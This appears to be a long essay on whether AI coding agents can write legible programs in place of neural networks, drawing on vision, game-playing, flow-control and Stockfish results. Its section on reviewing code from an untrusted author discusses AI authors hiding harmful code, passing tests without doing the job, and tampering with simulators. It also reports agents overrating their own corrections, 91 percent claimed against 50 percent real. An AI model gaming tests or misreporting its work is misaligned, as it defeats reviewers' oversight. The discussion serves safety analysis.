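The hand-engineered vision systems contain only what people had time to write and maintain. AI systems can now write and revise code much faster than people, and their programs match or beat trained networks in many games and control problems. Most of these problems let a program work from a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of a ball. AI-written classifiers remain far behind trained networks on ordinary photographs. Some of the most accurate AI-written programs are also too large for anyone to follow as a whole.

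### The case for plain code

Segerie and Gédéon proposed that language models build an AI through reviewed changes to its code, and they expect cheap AI labor to make plain code competitive. They point out that the chess engine Stockfish was superhuman before it used a neural network. Language models have also written short reward functions, formulas that score a simulated robot's behavior during training, and these worked better than human experts' versions. To estimate how much code a humanlike AI would take, Segerie and Gédéon suppose that someone learns a new concept every minute for twenty years, or about ten million concepts. At ten lines per concept, the AI would take 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's macOS.

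The estimate assumes that a concept fits in ten lines of code, which is doubtful for a concept like "chair". Segerie and Gédéon recognize the problem and call the main uncertainty "non-connectionism scalability", meaning whether a general, humanlike system has to be one large, densely connected network or could consist of separate parts that people can explain. They mention that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters. So people can isolate and explain some of what a network learns, though somebody would still have to turn it into code.

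In their own experiment, they trained one small network to recognize petals and another to recognize the disk in the middle of a flower, then combined them into a detector for flower heads that was right 85 percent of the time. The full flower detector reached 76 percent on a test with equal numbers of flower and non-flower pictures, where guessing gives 50 percent. (A reader's comment quotes an earlier figure of 79 percent.) An ordinary small network reached 92 percent, so the full detector made three times as many mistakes.

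This prototype tested what happens when a decision has to pass through parts that people have named, like the lesion detectors in the retinal program. The parts were trained networks, so it was not really a test of plain code. The loss was large, but the prototype was built quickly with tiny networks, and a better design might lose much less.

### Features written by a language model

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, left neural networks out of the finished system altogether. In their method, LeaPR, a language model writes each feature as a short Python function, and decision trees combine the features. The more accurate of their two procedures on images grows a tree in these steps:

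1. Put all the training examples in one group.
2. Find the group that accounts for the most errors.
3. Tell the language model which questions led to that group and what kinds of example it contains, and ask for new functions that might separate them.
4. Try the new functions, along with those written for earlier splits on the same branch, and keep the function and cutoff that divide the group best.
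5. Go back to step 2, up to 1,000 times.

The functions that survive become the features for a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees.

For example, one group of handwritten digits consisted mostly of 8s and 5s. The language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote a 30-line function that counts the ends of pen strokes by looking for dark pixels with only one dark neighbor. A 5 is an open stroke with two ends, while an 8 has few or none because it is made of closed loops.

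The table shows accuracy on two standard collections of small gray images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

| System | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained network | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| LeaPR with GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| LeaPR with GPT-4o mini, an older model | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |

LeaPR made 2.6 times as many mistakes as the best network on digits and 1.3 times as many on clothing. These tests provide little evidence about its features, though, because a forest that used raw pixels did almost as well. On clothing, the features added only 0.2 points.

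The language model was also at a disadvantage because it saw the names of the categories but none of the pictures. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini halved the errors on digits. Current models are much stronger than either, so these results probably understate what LeaPR could do now.

Chess is a better test because the raw input is nearly useless to a decision tree. A forest given only the piece on each square chose the same move as Stockfish 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for random moves. With GPT-5 mini's features, agreement rose to 33.5 percent. A transformer trained on 250 times as many positions reached 30.3 percent. But the same kind of transformer reached 58.5 percent with ten times as much data as that, while LeaPR's forests gained almost nothing from data beyond 200,000 positions.

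Poesia and Sampaio think part of the problem is that LeaPR computes every feature directly from the input instead of building some features from others. Human designers of vision systems had the same difficulty.

The readable features helped explain a failure. Waterbirds is a collection of pictures in which some land birds appear over water and some water birds over land. A LeaPR classifier correctly identified every land bird on land but only 84 percent of those over water. For one misclassified land bird, two of the three most influential features measured greenery in the middle of the picture, as their descriptions stated. Other features described the bird, but the forest did not use them. The classifier had learned a misleading pattern, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma, and here a person could read it in plain words. To find the relevant features among hundreds, however, Poesia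 and Sampaio needed SHAP, a post-hoc tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

### Photographs and medical images

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) tested a harder task than reading digits: classifying the tiny color photographs of CIFAR-10, on which scattering features reached about 82 percent accuracy. In one experiment, the program described each picture by counting 128 visual words in each quarter of the image, much as the old pipelines did. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at 192 pictures per category and wrote the classifier's numbers itself, without training. It reached 29.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Ordinary training on 45,000 labeled pictures reached 58.7 percent with the same kind of counts. The rules barred Claude from running code on the pictures or computing statistics for each category. A coding agent,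 an AI system that writes, runs and revises programs, could normally do both, so it might have done better.

Claude's classifier scored 96.1 percent when a trained network, DINOv2, first converted each picture into a set of tokens. To build it, Claude looked at five pictures containing each token, named the objects in them, and wrote a table of which tokens indicate which category. Anyone can read the table, but most of the recognition happened inside DINOv2, which is opaque.

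Coding agents had a smaller success of this kind in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026). They wrote programs that edit the last layer of a trained vision network so that it can recognize new classes. With five images per class, the edits matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, but with ten images per class they no longer had an advantage.

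AI-written vision programs that use no neural network have done better in medicine. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents labeled medical images and asked them to write programs that mark which pixels belong to a tumor, blood vessel or other structure. In one version, the agents had up to four hours on an ordinary processor and could use only classical methods, with no neural networks. In another, they had eight hours and could train networks from scratch.

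The table compares the best program any agent wrote for each task with nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network trained on a GPU. The score, called Dice, is twice the area shared by the program's marking and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Task | nnU-Net | AI-written, classical | AI-written, with networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart vessels on X-rays | 0.876 | 0.812 | 0.850 |
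| Fetal heart on ultrasound | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| Masses in the heart on ultrasound | 0.804 | 0.483 | 0.766 |
| Average of nine 2D tasks | 0.605 | 0.494 | 0.602 |
| Average of four 3D tasks | 0.779 | 0.685 | 0.664 |

The classical programs reached 82 percent of nnU-Net's score in 2D and 88 percent in 3D. If the shortfall from 1 counts as error, they had about 1.3 times nnU-Net's error in 2D and 1.4 times in 3D. Those ratios are much lower than the ratio of 3 for the hand-designed retinal program, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The 2D ratio looks small partly because nnU-Net did badly on some tasks, scoring only 0.09 on one.

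Allowing neural networks improved the agents' 2D programs in all 22 matched comparisons. It didn't help in 3D, probably because eight hours on an ordinary processor is too little time to train a 3D network well. A developer without GPUs might lose nothing in 3D by avoiding networks, but a developer with GPUs would lose some capability.

Cao and colleagues measured the programs' accuracy but not their legibility. A classical program can still contain a large fitted classifier, as the 2012 pipelines did, so these ratios are at best a low estimate of how much accuracy fully legible code would lose.

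### Programs that play games

A programmatic policy is ordinary code, with no neural network, that chooses an agent's actions. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve such programs for three Atari games. The finished programs were 125 to 146 lines long. In Breakout, the program scored 353, compared with 302 for DQN and 443 for PPO, two standard learned players. The programs received the positions and speeds of objects as numbers, so they didn't have to find anything on the screen.

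In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) went further by giving a coding agent a whole cycle of work, which Weng calls heuristic learning. The agent plays the game, studies recordings of what went wrong, edits the program and tests that older abilities still work.

The agent's first good Breakout program, for instance, scored 387. It never missed the ball, but the ball settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. The agent added a rule to aim slightly off target after a long spell without points, and the score rose to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls raised it to 839. After a few more adjustments for the end of the game, the program reached 864, the highest possible score. This version read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Another version found them by color on the screen and also reached 864.

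The same method worked on some harder problems. A program that makes a simulated four-legged robot walk scored about 6,000, in the range of common learned controllers. It combines a rhythmic gait with short-range planning. To plan, it tries out movements in a copy of the simulator, which many learned controllers don't use. In the first-person shooter VizDoom, a program that found enemies and supplies from the colors on the screen averaged 557 points, but Weng gives no score for a trained network for comparison.

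Weng then ran the agent without supervision on 57 Atari games. On a scale where 1 means human performance, the programs had a median score of 0.83, taking the better of the two kinds of input for each game. Two versions of PPO had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. The programs did relatively well at tennis and bowling but much worse than PPO at several other games, including pinball. PPO dates from 2017, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best learned players. The comparison also leaves out the computing power that the coding agent used.

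In the game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves, one program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 movements and hardly reacting to what happened. The route is completely readable, but it would fail if the game started slightly differently.

Weng doubts the method extends to difficult perception tasks and cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. For robots, Weng suggests small networks to recognize objects and readable code for rules, tests and safety limits.

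### Controlling a flowing liquid

Written code has a better chance in physical control problems, since a few sensor readings often contain most of the information a controller needs. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compared AI-written controllers with learned ones on 13 simulated problems, such as reducing drag or keeping a film of liquid smooth. Both approaches could use the same amount of simulation. The best AI-written controllers beat the best learned ones on eight problems, matched them on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, the AI-written controller reduced drag by almost 40 percent and the best learned one by about 30 percent.

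To smooth a falling film of liquid, the program controls a row of jets. For each jet, it takes several readings of the flow just upstream, where 1 is the normal level, and computes

shape = average − 0.585 · slope + 0.922 · curvature − 0.228 · last reading

with the average and the last reading measured as differences from 1. It then sets the jet to

action = −0.348 · (shape 11 steps earlier) · 0.95^j + 0.026

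where j is the jet's position in the row. Suppose there are only three readings, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.2, as a wave passes. The average is 0.267 above normal, the slope from first to last is 0.2, and the curvature, or how far the middle reading exceeds the average of the two ends, is 0.5. The shape is 0.267 − 0.117 + 0.461 − 0.046 = 0.565, most of which comes from the curvature. Eleven steps later, a jet with j = 0 gets the action −0.348 × 0.565 + 0.026 = −0.17. The program also ignores very small actions and smooths the rest over time.

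A person can follow this rule and see why it works. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to the jet. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the rule and changed only a few numbers, such as the delay, which it shortened from 11 steps to 8. But nobody can say why the curvature is weighted by 0.922 rather than 0.8, except that 0.922 scored well. Garnier and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a physical model of the film.

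More information didn't make the programs better. In one drag-reduction problem, the agent's score fell from −0.12 with a limited set of sensors to −0.33 with measurements from the whole flow. The best learned controller scored about 0 using the limited sensors. Agents may have trouble deciding which of many measurements matter, and interpreting a photograph consists almost entirely of such decisions.

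### Are AI programmers better than human ones?

If human effort limited the old record, it matters whether AI writes better programs than people do. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with 12 strategy games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs submitted by people. Programs by Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in six games. No AI system ranked first in the other six, and the best AI program in the hero-combat game LOTA came 15th against a field of 200. AI programs ranked first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. Tripling the number of practice matches for another model, GLM-5.3, improved its rank in two of four difficult games, but it didn't reach first place in any of them.

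GLM-5.3's work on a program that plays *Dorado*, a mining and combat game, comes close to what Segerie and Gédéon had in mind. The program rose from 41st place to 2nd through a series of small changes. One stopped it from counting dead miners as workers. Another concentrated upgrades on two heroes, which moved it from 14th to 3rd. A reviewer could have read each change and understood its purpose.

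AI programmers also wrote programs that cooperated well. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), programs written by coding agents scored highest in all three versions of a card game played with independently developed partners. In one version, their best score exceeded a human reference score.

### New tracks and larger mazes

Supporters of programmatic policies have often claimed that code copes better than neural networks with situations it wasn't built for. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) examines the evidence, which comes from programs found by older search methods. In a car-racing simulator, earlier researchers had found that programs could finish unfamiliar tracks on which networks crashed. But the networks also drove faster on the training tracks, taking 54 seconds a lap on one of them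 compared with 61 for the program, which may be why they crashed on the unfamiliar ones.

The training reward at each moment was

β · (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − speed · (distance from the center)

Rajabpour and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable. On one training track, only 13 of 30 networks then learned to finish, averaging 77 seconds a lap. Of those, 76 percent also finished one unfamiliar track and 69 percent finished another. On a second training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also finished two unfamiliar tracks and were faster than the programs on all three tracks. So caution explains much of the programs' advantage, though most of the cautious networks never learned to finish the track they trained on.

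In a grid world, networks that saw the whole grid failed when it grew to 100 by 100 squares. Networks that received only the few readings available to the programs, plus their own last action, got perfect scores on four of five tasks at that size, compared with two for the programs. Part of the apparent advantage of code therefore came from choosing a few relevant inputs, which designers can also do for a network.

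### Programs inside a trained network

Instead of replacing a whole network, AI programmers can replace some of its parts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which other words each word draws information from. They recorded where each head directed its attention on simple stories, showed a summary to a language model, and asked for a Python function that would produce the same pattern from the text alone. They scored each function by

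match = (sum of the smaller weights) / (sum of the larger weights)

If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the first word and 0.3 on the previous one, a function that puts all its attention on the first word scores (0.7 + 0) / (1 + 0.3) = 0.54.

Writing the 1,664 functions for four models cost about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads with the best-matching functions raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent, and replacing 30 to 40 percent didn't significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests.

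But many of those heads were doing little. In two of the three models tested this way, deleting the heads had nearly the same effect on the question-answering tests as replacing them with functions, until a third to a half were gone. Many of the best-matching functions mostly direct attention to the first word. The best function for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head (96 percent of the time for GPT-2 and almost 100 percent for TinyLlama), so the language model had limited ability to explain a particular head.

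The functions also replace only the choice of which words to take information from. Trained weights still determine what information moves between words and what the rest of the network does with it. The result is useful for post-hoc interpretation, but the network is still far from legible by construction.

### How much of the code can anyone follow?

LeaPR's largest chess model uses up to 50,000 lines of Python. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about four working weeks to read it. Most of the functions are short and come with descriptions, so each is easy to read, but as with the Fisher vector pipelines, the final decision is much harder to follow. Each of the 500 trees can make up to 50 comparisons, so a single prediction can depend on as many as 25,000. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that people can trace a single decision tree from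 root to leaf, but even one tree becomes cumbersome when there are many features.

The falling-film controller and Kuang and colleagues' Atari programs are small enough to read in full. So are the rule sets in Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. Their coding model adds one rule at a time after seeing a sample of labeled examples. The rule sets were competitive with the best rule-learning methods on tabular data and much better on text. Those rule-learning methods are also readable, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap with opaque methods.

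Small programs can contain opaque parts too. One of Garnier and colleagues' drag-reduction controllers multiplies the sensor readings by a list of fitted weights, which is no easier to interpret than any other linear classifier. The agents in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) could also include decision trees and regression models fitted to data in their programs.

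Weng argues that the number of lines matters less than how many rules, states and tests a programmer has to keep in mind when making a change. A 500-line program with separate, well-tested parts may be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other. Programs that grow by adding exceptions tend to become entangled in this way unless someone regularly simplifies them. Coding agents can do that work, but they can also maintain more complexity than a person can, so a program might remain manageable for its AI author long after people can no longer understand it.

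### Reviewing code from an untrusted author

Segerie and Gédéon accept that the AI writing the code would be an opaque network whose safety nobody could guarantee, so only the finished, reviewed program would leave the laboratory. Their working hypothesis is also that this AI isn't skillfully hiding bad intentions.

The proposal depends heavily on that assumption. A commenter brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. The winning tricks can look like ordinary mistakes, so the commenter concluded that guarding fully against malicious code means guarding against all bugs. One partial remedy is a strict style guide like the one NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses, which requires a fixed limit on most loops and forbids functions that call themselves. Automatic checkers can enforce such rules, but they would not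 detect a cutoff chosen so that a detector fails in one particular situation, and a program with hundreds of unexplained numbers has many places to hide one.

Testing can catch some of what reviewers miss. Segerie and Gédéon recommend the example of the database program SQLite, which they say has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. But an AI author may write code that passes the tests without doing the job. Garnier and colleagues had to forbid their agents to alter the simulator, read its hidden variables or copy it to look ahead. They discarded any controller that broke these rules, which they could do because they knew which shortcuts to look for.

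An honest AI author can also be wrong about its own work. Cao and colleagues had their agents inspect and correct the markings their programs made on new medical images. The agents rated 91 percent of the corrected cases as improved, but only 50 percent had improved. The same agents made much better corrections and overtook nnU-Net on average when they were given the true score after each attempt, but nobody has that score for a new patient. Similarly, reviewers of vision code can't tell from reading a change whether the program will recognize more tumors.

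These problems get harder as programs grow. Segerie and Gédéon calculate that someone who read one ten-line concept a minute, day and night, would need twenty years to review 100 million lines. A large team could divide the work if the program had parts with simple, accurate descriptions, as Flint's definition of a comprehensible artifact requires. Otherwise, people would have to leave most of the reviewing to other AI systems, and would need some reason to trust them.

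## Does the record of vision carry over to other tasks?

Recognizing objects is probably one of the hardest tasks for people to program by hand. Chess is easier, because its rules are exact and players have names for much of what matters in a position. A chess program that people could read was still among the best in the world in early 2020, more than seven years after AlexNet. Then a small neural network did better at evaluating positions, the one step for which people had no exact rule. How much it matters that a readable program plays worse depends on what the program is for.

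### A chess program people could read

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008. To choose a move, it searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops partway and uses an evaluation, a formula that scores how good a position looks. It then works backward from these scores, assuming each side will choose its best move.

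A method called alpha-beta search avoids most of this work. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A scores +0.3 against the best reply. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it tries gives a score of −1.0. The opponent could choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than −1.0, and Stockfish drops B without looking at the other replies.

Until 2020, people wrote the evaluation as well. It added up scores for chess concepts such as the number of pieces, king safety and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. Many concepts had one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two. If a passed pawn were worth 0.2 in the middlegame and 0.8 in the endgame, it would count as 0.5 halfway between the two phases.

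Segerie and Gédéon use Stockfish as evidence that readable code can improve without growing. They count about 14,000 lines of code throughout versions 1 to 10, which someone reading 300 lines an hour could finish in little more than a working week. Some releases even shrank. According to the Stockfish blog, the developers removed about 1,500 more lines than they added in version 2.1. Over the same ten versions, the program's Elo rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528. Elo ratings predict results by the formula

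expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With d = 780, version 10 should score about 99 percent against version 1.

In Flint's terms, people did the design, but they used an automatic score rather than their own judgment to choose which changes to keep. Volunteers' computers played thousands of games between the current program and a version with the proposed change, and the developers kept the change if it won. At its peak in 2019, this testing system used 17,466 processor cores and played 25,600 games a minute.

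People could read every rule in the program, but they couldn't follow the whole decision because a single move could depend on millions of evaluated positions. The rules didn't make it play like a person either. In the 2023 forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one participant wrote that the hand-written evaluation had always led to "typical computer play".

Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, was the last version with only a hand-written evaluation. Its developers measured it as 50 rating points stronger than version 10 and 150 points stronger than the version that had lost a match to AlphaZero two years earlier. In October 2019, Stockfish also beat a version of Leela, a neural-network program, in the final of TCEC, the main championship for chess programs. Leela had won the previous season. Readable chess programs were therefore still improving and winning when a network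 replaced their evaluation.

### A small network takes over

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a type of network from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It computes a position's score from basic inputs, mainly where the pieces are. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained it on scores from searches of millions of positions, so it learned to estimate a search's result without searching. Those scores probably came from Stockfish. If so, the hand-written evaluation helped to produce the training data for the network that replaced it, much as COLMAP helped to train VGGT-Ω.

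Either evaluation could run inside the same program, so this comparison is cleaner than any in vision. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games in which the learned evaluation won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63.0 percent, a lead of 93 Elo. In slower games with more computing power, the lead was 89 Elo. This single change gained nearly twice as much as all the work on version 11.

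The network achieved this even though it typically halves the number of positions the program can examine per second. Its evaluations were accurate enough to make up for the slower search.

| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 against version 10, both hand-written | 50 | 57% |
| Learned against hand-written evaluation, August 2020 | 93 | 63% |
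| Version 12, with the network, against version 11 | about 130 | 68% |
| Learned against hand-written evaluation, early 2024 | about 250 | 81% |

Doggers reports the figure for version 12 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. It is an estimate and includes the effect of other changes to the program. The last figure comes from the project's documentation, as quoted in a forum post called *SF wiki exploration*.

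The Stockfish developers measured gains of up to 46 points from version 16 to 17, up to 46 from 17 to 18, and up to 44 from 18 to 19, which came out in 2026. If we add these gains to the 250 points, the hand-written evaluation would now be nearly 400 points behind and would win about a tenth of the available game points. This probably overstates the gap, since some of the gains came from better search, which would have helped a hand-written evaluation too.

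Neglect also explains part of the widening, as it did in vision. Once the network arrived, the developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluation and kept it only for positions where one side was far ahead, because speed mattered more than accuracy there. They deleted it in mid-2023, and NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation. The evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, and in three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's strength by only about 2 Elo. The developers had hoped to find useful inputs for the network in the old code, but they never did. Similarly, in vision, Chatfield and colleagues found that adding a Fisher vector to a good network's output barely changed the score.

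The initial lead of about 90 points can't be due to neglect, because people had been working hard on the hand-written evaluation until a few months before.

People still design much of Stockfish. They write the search, and they have added network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat and how pairs of pawns are positioned. These inputs made the program stronger, but nobody can read how the network combines them.

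### Is vision the exception?

Chess programs can calculate exactly which position follows from a move, so search can correct many of the mistakes in their evaluation, which only has to be roughly right. Camera geometry does much the same for SIFT, but object classifiers have no such exact model to rely on. LeaPR's AI-written chess features, used without deep search, fell far behind a transformer trained on much more data.

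The computer scientist Rich Sutton draws a more general conclusion in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds the systems back, and that the breakthroughs come from search and learning, which can use ever more computing power. One of his examples is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to imitate human understanding of the game.

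Michael Nielsen, who says he is not an expert in the field, replies that Deep Blue also depended on much expert knowledge. It examined about 200 million positions per second, but it scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One of these features gave a rook stuck behind a pawn about half the value it would have had with nothing in front of it, provided the pawn could move out of the way by capturing an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

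Nielsen guesses that a system like AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if it had run on the computers of 1997. Sutton may be right about what "ultimately" works best, but people who need a system now can't infer from that what will work best over the next five or ten years. Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation until 23 years after Deep Blue's victory.

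Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. Saying that these aren't AI amounts to defining AI as whatever human-designed methods do badly. Nielsen adds that better algorithms that people understood have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster computers have. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, who thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende says that progress in physics and protein folding came from combining learning with known facts such as symmetries.

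Vision researchers are having a similar argument. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) disputes a claim that 3D models of a scene are one more hand-crafted step that learning will make unnecessary. It argues that an object's shape is a physical quantity that people can measure, for example with a CT scanner, and not a designer's theory of how seeing works. If that is right, future systems may keep some intermediate results that people can check. The paper also suggests that networks need fewer examples when they learn from 3D data, but its evidence compares systems that do quite different tasks.

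Segerie and Gédéon think their proposal for AI-written code is compatible with the bitter lesson, because the lesson favors computing power and search and doesn't single out deep learning. Stockfish before 2020 supports them, since its developers used enormous amounts of computing to select readable changes. But Sutton also warns against building in human concepts, which their reply doesn't address, and a program that people can follow has to consist largely of concepts they understand. If the AI programmers are allowed to use any code that scores well, they are likely to produce the kind of tangle that Flint expects from search. Requiring them to keep the code readable rules out some of the better programs, and Stockfish's evaluation shows that these can be a lot better.

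Vision is a hard case but probably not an exceptional one. Sorting, bookkeeping and much of route planning are easier for human designers. But people most want legible AI for jobs such as giving medical advice or running a company. These jobs involve language and loosely defined judgments, so I expect them to be more like recognizing a chair than sorting a list.

### How large a loss is affordable?

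Some tasks don't require the strongest system available. The Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could play the human world champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. Someone who wants an unbeatable opponent, or wants to find the blunders in a game between two people, would lose almost nothing by using this readable program, even though it is hundreds of rating points weaker than the newest one.

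Segerie and Gédéon imagine a household robot that picks up potatoes and loads the dishwasher. Once a legible robot does these tasks reliably, it doesn't matter much that an opaque one could do them slightly better.

A stronger system may still reach the same standard with less computing. The Stockfish developers estimate that someone who moved from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 could analyze games at least six times as fast with roughly the same quality. For a company that analyzes millions of games, this would noticeably lower the computing bill.

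In a contest, even a small disadvantage can decide the result. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 final with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Its score of 59 percent corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo. A program 250 Elo behind its opponent would score about 19 percent on average and would have no realistic chance of winning the match.

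Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation might still do well against weaker opposition. In *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a hobbyist named Kovaci ran Stockfish 13 with that evaluation against fifty versions of other programs in July 2026. It scored 59.6 percent over 2,000 very fast games, but against its toughest opponent it won only 4 of 40 games and lost 17. The current Stockfish wasn't among the opponents, and games this fast may favor an evaluation that runs quickly, so this is weak evidence about how the old code would do against the best programs today.

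Trading, cyberdefense and the market for AI assistants are competitive in the same way. If one company accepts a legibility requirement and its rivals don't, it may lose its customers while its product is still useful. A rule that applied to everyone would change this. If a chess championship admitted only programs with hand-written evaluations, no entrant would be at a disadvantage for using one. This is one reason Segerie and Gédéon's plan needs an international agreement. But an agreement can't help with opponents who ignore it, so legible cyberdefense systems would still have to cope with attackers who use opaque ones.

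Medical screening fits neither description well. A regulator can set a minimum accuracy, and no rival has to lose for a patient to benefit. But each extra needless referral from the hand-designed retinal program would have burdened a patient. When every error harms someone, even a program that meets the minimum has a remaining loss of accuracy that must be weighed against whatever harm people can prevent by reading it.

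### Can developers train for transparency?

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, takes a different lesson from Sutton. Filan accepts that people may find it hard to design systems by hand that are both capable and very transparent, and hopes to get transparency from training. Developers would add a penalty for being hard to understand:

training score = error + λ · (difficulty of understanding the network)

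Ideally, making a system legible by construction would reduce its performance little or not at all. The purpose is to let developers check, before releasing a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. Filan gives two main reasons for optimism. Networks often do well even when researchers restrict their weights severely. Rudin's argument about the Rashomon set also suggests that some of the many equally good networks may be easy to understand.

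A critic answered that this is like saying that because there are many professional basketball players, some of them must be short. The critic also looked at the results of the decision-tree method that had disappointed Flint. On the task most typical of neural networks, recognizing certain consonants in recorded speech, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75. If the shortfall from 1 is counted as error, the tree's error was five times the network's. The critic thought that even if transparency research went very well, a system people understood in detail might still cost a hundred times as much as an opaque one.

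They also disagreed about whether vision is a hard case. The critic expected most other networks to be harder to understand than image classifiers, especially networks that outperform people, because people already have concepts for what is in a picture. Filan thought planning was much more likely than image recognition to rest on clear algorithms that people could state mathematically. The driving results favor Filan on whether people can write a good planner, since rule-based planners kept up with learned ones. But they don't show whether people could understand the planning a network has learned, which may work quite differently.

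Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, is more pessimistic. Soares takes the bitter lesson to mean that the fastest way to build more powerful AI will probably continue to give researchers little insight into how it works. Soares writes that researchers once hoped to understand minds, but most now train huge networks on huge amounts of data. One reader found it strange to call the field less scientific now that it has working systems to study, and noted that the Wright brothers solved steering only after their gliders flew well enough to experiment with.

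Soares expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of coincidences and hacks, and thinks that anyone who untangled it would see how to make the network more powerful, probably before seeing how to make it safe. Soares suggests that one sign of real understanding would be writing small programs by hand that do things people could previously get only from training. The handwritten curve detectors are a modest example.

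If Soares is right, legible systems could remain less capable even if people learned a great deal from building them, because competitors who don't care about legibility could use the same knowledge in their own networks. Stockfish's developers did this when they turned ideas about threats and pawns into inputs for a network that nobody can read.
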